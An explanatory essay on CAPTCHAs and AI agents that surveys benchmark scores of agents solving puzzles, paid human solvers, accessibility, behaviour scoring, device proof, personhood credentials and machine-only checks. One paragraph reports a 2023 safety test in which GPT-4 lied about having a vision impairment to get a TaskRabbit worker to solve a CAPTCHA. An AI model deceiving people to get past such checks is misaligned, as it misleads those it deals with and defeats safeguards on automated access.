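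In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) studied more than 3,600 users of a university's account service over 13 months. The users got better at the tick-box with practice, and their speed depended on whether they were opening an account or recovering a password. The researchers concluded that websites should stop using this version of reCAPTCHA and others like it.

### AI agents meet the puzzles

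Each attack program in the 2023 comparison handled one type of puzzle. An *AI agent*, which uses a language model to look at the screen and decide where to click and type, can attempt any type. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test with 20 types of puzzle, people solved 93.3% and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%.

That gap soon narrowed. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved every puzzle of one older type, in which the visitor selects an animal, and 80% to 90% of another, a logic puzzle called Bingo. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on plain web pages, 79% when distracting material surrounded them, and 62% of the harder versions available for some types. The main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would also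 have failed the cluttered and harder versions.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests people and agents on 4,000 new puzzles based on the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld.

| Who tried the 4,000 puzzles | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| People (two of them) | 94.1% |
| Small model after training on such puzzles | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% |
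| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% |
| The same small model before training | 11.4% |

The best general model therefore did about as well as a small, specially trained one, though the human baseline is weak because it comes from only two people. The averages also hide large differences between puzzle types. People added up the dice in a picture correctly 83% of the time, while no model did better than 22.5%. In choosing all the matching pictures in a grid, a task familiar to many from reCAPTCHA, people scored 65.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 64%.

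In *MCA-Bench* (2025), another small model trained on each type of puzzle had already beaten people at some of them. It picked out vowels with 97.5% accuracy, against 80.5% for people, but scored only 52% on upside-down letters, where people scored 94%.

Some websites' puzzles are still hard for newer models. *DarKnight* (October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on puzzles from the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, and the model solved fewer than half.

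All of these scores are far above the 5% at which von Ahn's group counted a CAPTCHA as broken. A site could try to compensate by requiring more puzzles. Suppose that people solve 94.1% of puzzles and a program solves 71.7%, as in *CaptchaArena*, and that all puzzles are equally hard. To admit 95% of people and no more than one program in 10,000, the site would need to set about 80 puzzles and allow eight mistakes. At ten seconds a puzzle, that takes over 13 minutes.

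The alternative is to use only the puzzles that programs do worst at, or to invent new ones. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types, many of which involve movement, depth or dragging pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best agent, which used GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

The gap is that large partly because of how they chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if an earlier trial showed that people nearly always solved it and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved fewer than 30%. This is a sensible way to build a CAPTCHA, but it means the 5.9% reflects the selected puzzles more than agents' general ability. The figure will also go out of date, as the best agent's 40% on the older puzzles of *Open CaptchaWorld* did within a year.

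### Hiring people to pass

Cost as well as difficulty protects Liu and colleagues' puzzles from AI agents, but spammers can pay people instead. GPT-5.2's scores by type imply that it solved eight of the 135 puzzles. The attempt cost $3,122, or about $390 per success, which few spammers would pay. Commercial services employ people to solve CAPTCHAs, and some charge as little as 50 cents per thousand. At that price, $390 would buy 780,000 solutions. Even if the new puzzles cost a hundred times as much because they take longer, $390 would still buy 7,800.

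Services have sold human puzzle-solving since at least 2010, when researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found some that charged $1,000 per million puzzles. At 50 cents per thousand, someone who solves 300 an hour would earn 15 cents an hour if the service kept nothing for itself.

A human check is correct to pass a paid solver, because the solver is a person. The check can still deter spammers by adding to the cost of each account, but a twentieth of a cent deters only those whose accounts are worth almost nothing.

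In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 tried to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA through TaskRabbit, a site where people offer to run errands. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the solution. The lie was believable because many people have this problem.

### People whom the puzzles shut out

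Blind people usually read the web with a *screen reader*, a program that turns the text on a page into speech or braille. If a screen reader could interpret a CAPTCHA, other programs could too, so the puzzle has to be unreadable to the tool that blind visitors depend on. All 20 types in *CaptchaArena* require the visitor to recognise something in a picture. A blind person would presumably solve almost none of them without help, however well the two sighted testers did.

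Many sites offer an audio version of the puzzle. This helps blind people who hear well, but it also lets attackers choose whichever version is easier for a program. In 2011, researchers showed that programs could beat the popular audio puzzles of the time, and speech recognition has improved greatly since. Adding noise to the recording makes it harder for the people it was meant to help. Some sites instead set a simple sum, which a screen reader can read aloud, but this barely slows a program down and creates an obstacle for people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers.

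Someone who cannot solve any version of the puzzle loses an email account or a place in a ticket queue, and in some countries may have grounds to sue the site. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such checks may burden people with disabilities more than others. But all 27 of their new types of check depend on sight, so a site that used them would still need an alternative for people who cannot see them.

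People have also learned from puzzles to follow any instructions in a verification box. Criminals now use fake checks to get visitors to paste a command into their computers. The command installs software that steals passwords.

### Watching how the visitor behaves

Since programs can often give the right answer, many sites have begun to look at how the visitor reaches it. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people and agents on two kinds of picture puzzle. The two groups showed no detectable difference in how many they got right (p = 0.77), but the order of their clicks and how often they moved between rows and columns reliably distinguished people from agents.

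Song and colleagues built a similar idea into part of their test, requiring the agent to give the right answer and leave a plausible record of clicks and drags. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 23.8% on the same eight types of puzzle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71.3% to 45%. The defence looks strong, but without human scores nobody can say how many people such rules would reject, such as people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse or whose hands shake.

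Commercial services go further and usually drop the puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 runs in the background while someone uses a page and gives the site a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means the visit looks automated. The site decides how to respond to a low score, for example by refusing the visitor, asking for a code sent by text message, or holding a comment until someone has read it. Cloudflare's Turnstile also judges visitors without setting them a puzzle. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from problems that computers cannot solve to the detection of unusual behaviour.

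Such a score is a guess, based on how closely a visit resembles the honest ones among the many the service has already seen. Some of the evidence comes from the visitor's equipment. For example, the browser may be made to draw a hidden picture, which comes out slightly differently on different machines and so helps the service recognise a machine that has visited before.

The main privacy objection is that the more a company knows about people's browsing, the better it can score them. Searles and colleagues cite a count of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs, of which 97.3% used reCAPTCHA. People who avoid tracking give the service less information and can look suspicious for that reason. Searles and colleagues inspected 200 websites and visited each a second time through the anonymising network Tor, because its users often complain of more and harder puzzles.

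Most visitors lose no time to scoring, and a blind visitor whose visit looks ordinary never has to solve a picture puzzle, which is an important advantage. But a person who gets a low score usually learns neither the score nor the reason for it, whereas someone who fails a puzzle can see the puzzle and try again.

### Proof of a device

A second replacement gets evidence directly from the visitor's equipment. In 2021, Cloudflare estimated that people took 32 seconds to complete a typical CAPTCHA and together spent about 500 years on them every day. It proposed having people touch a *security key* instead, a small device that plugs into a computer and contains a secret code from its manufacturer. The key uses this code to sign a message from the website. The signature shows that a genuine key was used, but not whose, because the manufacturer puts the same code into a large batch of keys.

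Phones can do the same job with a built-in secure chip. Apple has included such a check in its devices since 2022. In 2026, Google announced that new versions of reCAPTCHA would have users scan a QR code with their phone, and that Android phones would need Google Play services to do this.

Device proof requires no particular skill or sense, so it can work for visitors who are blind or deaf. But it can exclude people without a recent phone and people who have deliberately installed a version of Android without Google's software. Critics therefore object that it gives Apple and Google a say over who may use the web. The usual reply is that a site can offer other ways to pass, but a site that has paid to keep programs out has little reason to maintain an alternative for a few visitors.

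Software can also operate a genuine phone, so somebody who wants a thousand accounts can buy phones and automate them. The check makes this more expensive, because a phone costs far more than a twentieth of a cent and a site can limit how many accounts one device may open.

### One credential for each person

Neither a puzzle nor a phone stops one person from opening many accounts. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human, notes that one person can pass CAPTCHAs repeatedly and create a new identity each time. Udi Manber had noticed the same thing at Yahoo in 2002.

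A puzzle could be used to count people if everyone had to solve it at the same moment, since nobody can take two tests at once. The review describes a suitable puzzle called FLIP, in which the user sees two orderings of the same pictures and picks the one that tells a sensible story. People were right 95% of the time and AI teams 60% to 76%, while guessing would give 50%. Those scores are from 2020, before language models could interpret pictures, and a check built on FLIP would now face the same problem as any other puzzle.

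In 2024, Steven Adler and a large group of colleagues from universities, companies and non-profit organisations proposed *personhood credentials* instead. The scheme works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials.
2. The issuer gives that person one credential, which they keep on their phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a mathematical demonstration that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
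4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym. The same person always has the same pseudonym on that site and a different one on every other site.

Unlike puzzles, the fourth step lets a site allow only one account per pseudonym, or ban a spammer and stop them from returning under a new name. Because the pseudonyms differ between sites, two sites cannot work out that they have the same visitor. The design should also prevent the issuer from tracking the holder across the web.

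World ID, from a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is the best-known working system of this type and has enrolled millions of people. A metal sphere called the Orb issues the ID. It photographs a person's irises, turns the pattern into a code and checks that nobody has enrolled with that code before. Applicants need no identity papers, which matters in countries where many people have none.

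Data-protection authorities have objected to the Orb, partly because people cannot change their irises as they can a stolen password, and because many had enrolled in return for cryptocurrency. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, and Spain's regulator ordered a halt in March 2024. The company replies that the Orb does not need to keep the photographs and that a site receives only a proof, never the iris code. This addresses concerns about websites better than concerns about the company, since people still have to trust whoever built the Orb.

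Adler's group also acknowledged that a single issuer could refuse people or withdraw their credentials, and that compulsory credentials could make people afraid to speak anonymously. They recommended having several competing issuers and continuing to allow access without a credential. Allowing access without a credential weakens the protection, because spammers will use whichever route has the fewest checks, so each site has to choose how much to reserve for credential holders.

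People can also sell or lend a credential. Limiting each person to one restricts the supply, which is a great improvement on puzzles, but the credential then shows only that an issuer once met a human being, who may not be the one now at the keyboard.

### Why the new checks say nothing about intelligence

Distorted-word puzzles tested an ability, though a narrow one, so programs that learned to solve them had become more capable in at least that respect. The replacements pass or fail users for reasons that don't show whether the user has such an ability.

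| Check | Why an intelligent person can fail | Why an unintelligent program can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | They hide their browsing or share a connection with spammers | Its visit looks like an ordinary one |
| Device proof | They own no approved phone or key | Somebody runs it on an approved phone |
| Personhood credential | No issuer has enrolled them | Somebody lends it a credential |

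Whether a program passes one of these checks is therefore not evidence about machine intelligence. Even the strongest language model would fail an iris scan, because it has no irises. A judge in Turing's game decides from what the witness writes, whereas a credential, like a passport, doesn't require its holder to show that they can think.

Risk scores are the least clear case, since it takes some skill to imitate how a person moves a mouse. But a program can do this without understanding the page, and understanding the page perfectly doesn't guarantee humanlike clicks. Song and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Of the eight agents they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at solving the puzzles but ranked third once the manner of solving counted.

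### Which program, and on whose behalf

Websites once had little reason to admit programs that filled in forms. Now people may ask an AI agent to book a table or buy a train ticket, and a check that blocks every program turns away paying customers who have no wish to deceive the site. The site therefore needs to identify the program and who sent it, which a test for being human can't do.

One approach is for agents to sign their requests. Under Web Bot Auth, which Xu and colleagues described as a draft in March 2026, an agent's operator creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. A program without the secret key cannot produce the signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also lets a shop recognise a registered agent, connect it to a particular customer and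 control the payment.

Google has extended reCAPTCHA in the same direction. It classes a visitor as an agent if the visitor identifies itself as one, then scores the agent's apparent purpose, for example whether it is one person's assistant or part of a fleet that buys up tickets for resale.

Signatures help honest agents far more than they expose dishonest ones, because a spammer can leave requests unsigned. Robots.txt, the file websites have used since 1994 to ask programs to keep out, has a similar limit because it works only on programs whose owners choose to respect it. Unlike robots.txt, a signature can give a site a reason to let a program in. For unsigned requests, the site still relies on risk scores, device checks and puzzles.

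Xu and colleagues also point out that a signature shows who holds a key, but a website can't use it to determine whether a person, a simple script or an advanced agent is using that key. This hardly matters to a shop if the customer has authorised the payment. If an agent carried a personhood credential proving that one real person stood behind it, a ticket seller could limit each person to one agent, though people could still lend their credentials to friends or to strangers' agents.

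### Checks that only a machine should pass

Some sites restrict people rather than bots. On Moltbook, a discussion network that opened in January 2026, AI agents post and people may only watch. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, counted 44,411 posts in its first five days, and 12,684 agents that had posted or started a forum. Many of the popular posts were about power over other agents or humans, and some commentators took them as a sign of what machines do when left to themselves.

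That reading requires the posts to come from agents acting on their own, and Moltbook did little to ensure this. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an agent registered with an API key (a password that programs use) and did not have to name a human operator. Anyone with the key could write the post. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as AIs. A security breach soon forced the site offline, and its agents had to log in again. Meta bought Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

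Several programmers have tried to build a check that only AI agents can pass. *BOTCHA* gives visitors 50 maths problems and one second to answer them. Its makers complain that Moltbook claims to be for AI only but does not enforce this. Moltbook may have added a check later, since a copy of its instructions on LM Studio's website mentions a maths problem that agents, except trusted ones, may have to solve before a post appears.

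Browser Use's *Prove you are a robot* describes a subtler test, which the company gives agents when they sign up for its service. The test is a school maths problem with the numbers spelled out in a randomly chosen language and with symbols and stray capitals scattered through the text. In one example, the agent must work out how far a bird flies as it goes back and forth between two approaching trains until they meet. The numbers are in Toki Pona, an invented language in which *luka* means five. The arithmetic is simple. If the trains start 100 kilometres apart and travel at 20 and 30 kilometres an hour, they meet after two hours, so a bird flying at 50 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres. Most people could work that out in the time allowed, but few could decipher the question before it expired.

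These tests reverse Turing's game more completely than a CAPTCHA does. His machine had to pause over a sum and make mistakes on purpose to pass as human, while BOTCHA admits only visitors who calculate faster than any person could. Progress in AI makes human checks less effective, but a speed test of this sort should keep out unaided humans indefinitely, because people will not learn to solve 50 problems in a second.

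Passing such a check shows that a visitor is automated, but not that it is an agent. Xu and colleagues observe that a ten-line script can pass most of these checks, because arithmetic and code-breaking need no reasoning. BOTCHA's makers say that a person who writes a simple script shouldn't be able to pose as an agent, but such a script can solve 50 sums in a second.

Xu and colleagues' own test, aCAPTCHA, tries to tell agents apart from scripts and people. They define an agent as something that can act, reason and remember within a time limit too short for people. The visitor receives a scenario in ordinary language and must visit a series of web addresses in the right order, using what it learns at each step to find the next. A script that cannot reason fails to find the next address, and a person runs out of time. The evidence is still preliminary because Xu and colleagues tested real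 agents but simulated the human visitors, based on how fast people read and decide.

Even if the test separates all three perfectly, it can't show whether a post on Moltbook was the agent's own idea, which is what people wanted to know. An agent's owner can tell it to pass the check and then post a message word for word, much as spammers hire people to get past human checks. To detect this, the network would need to see the owner's instructions to the agent, which never reach the website.
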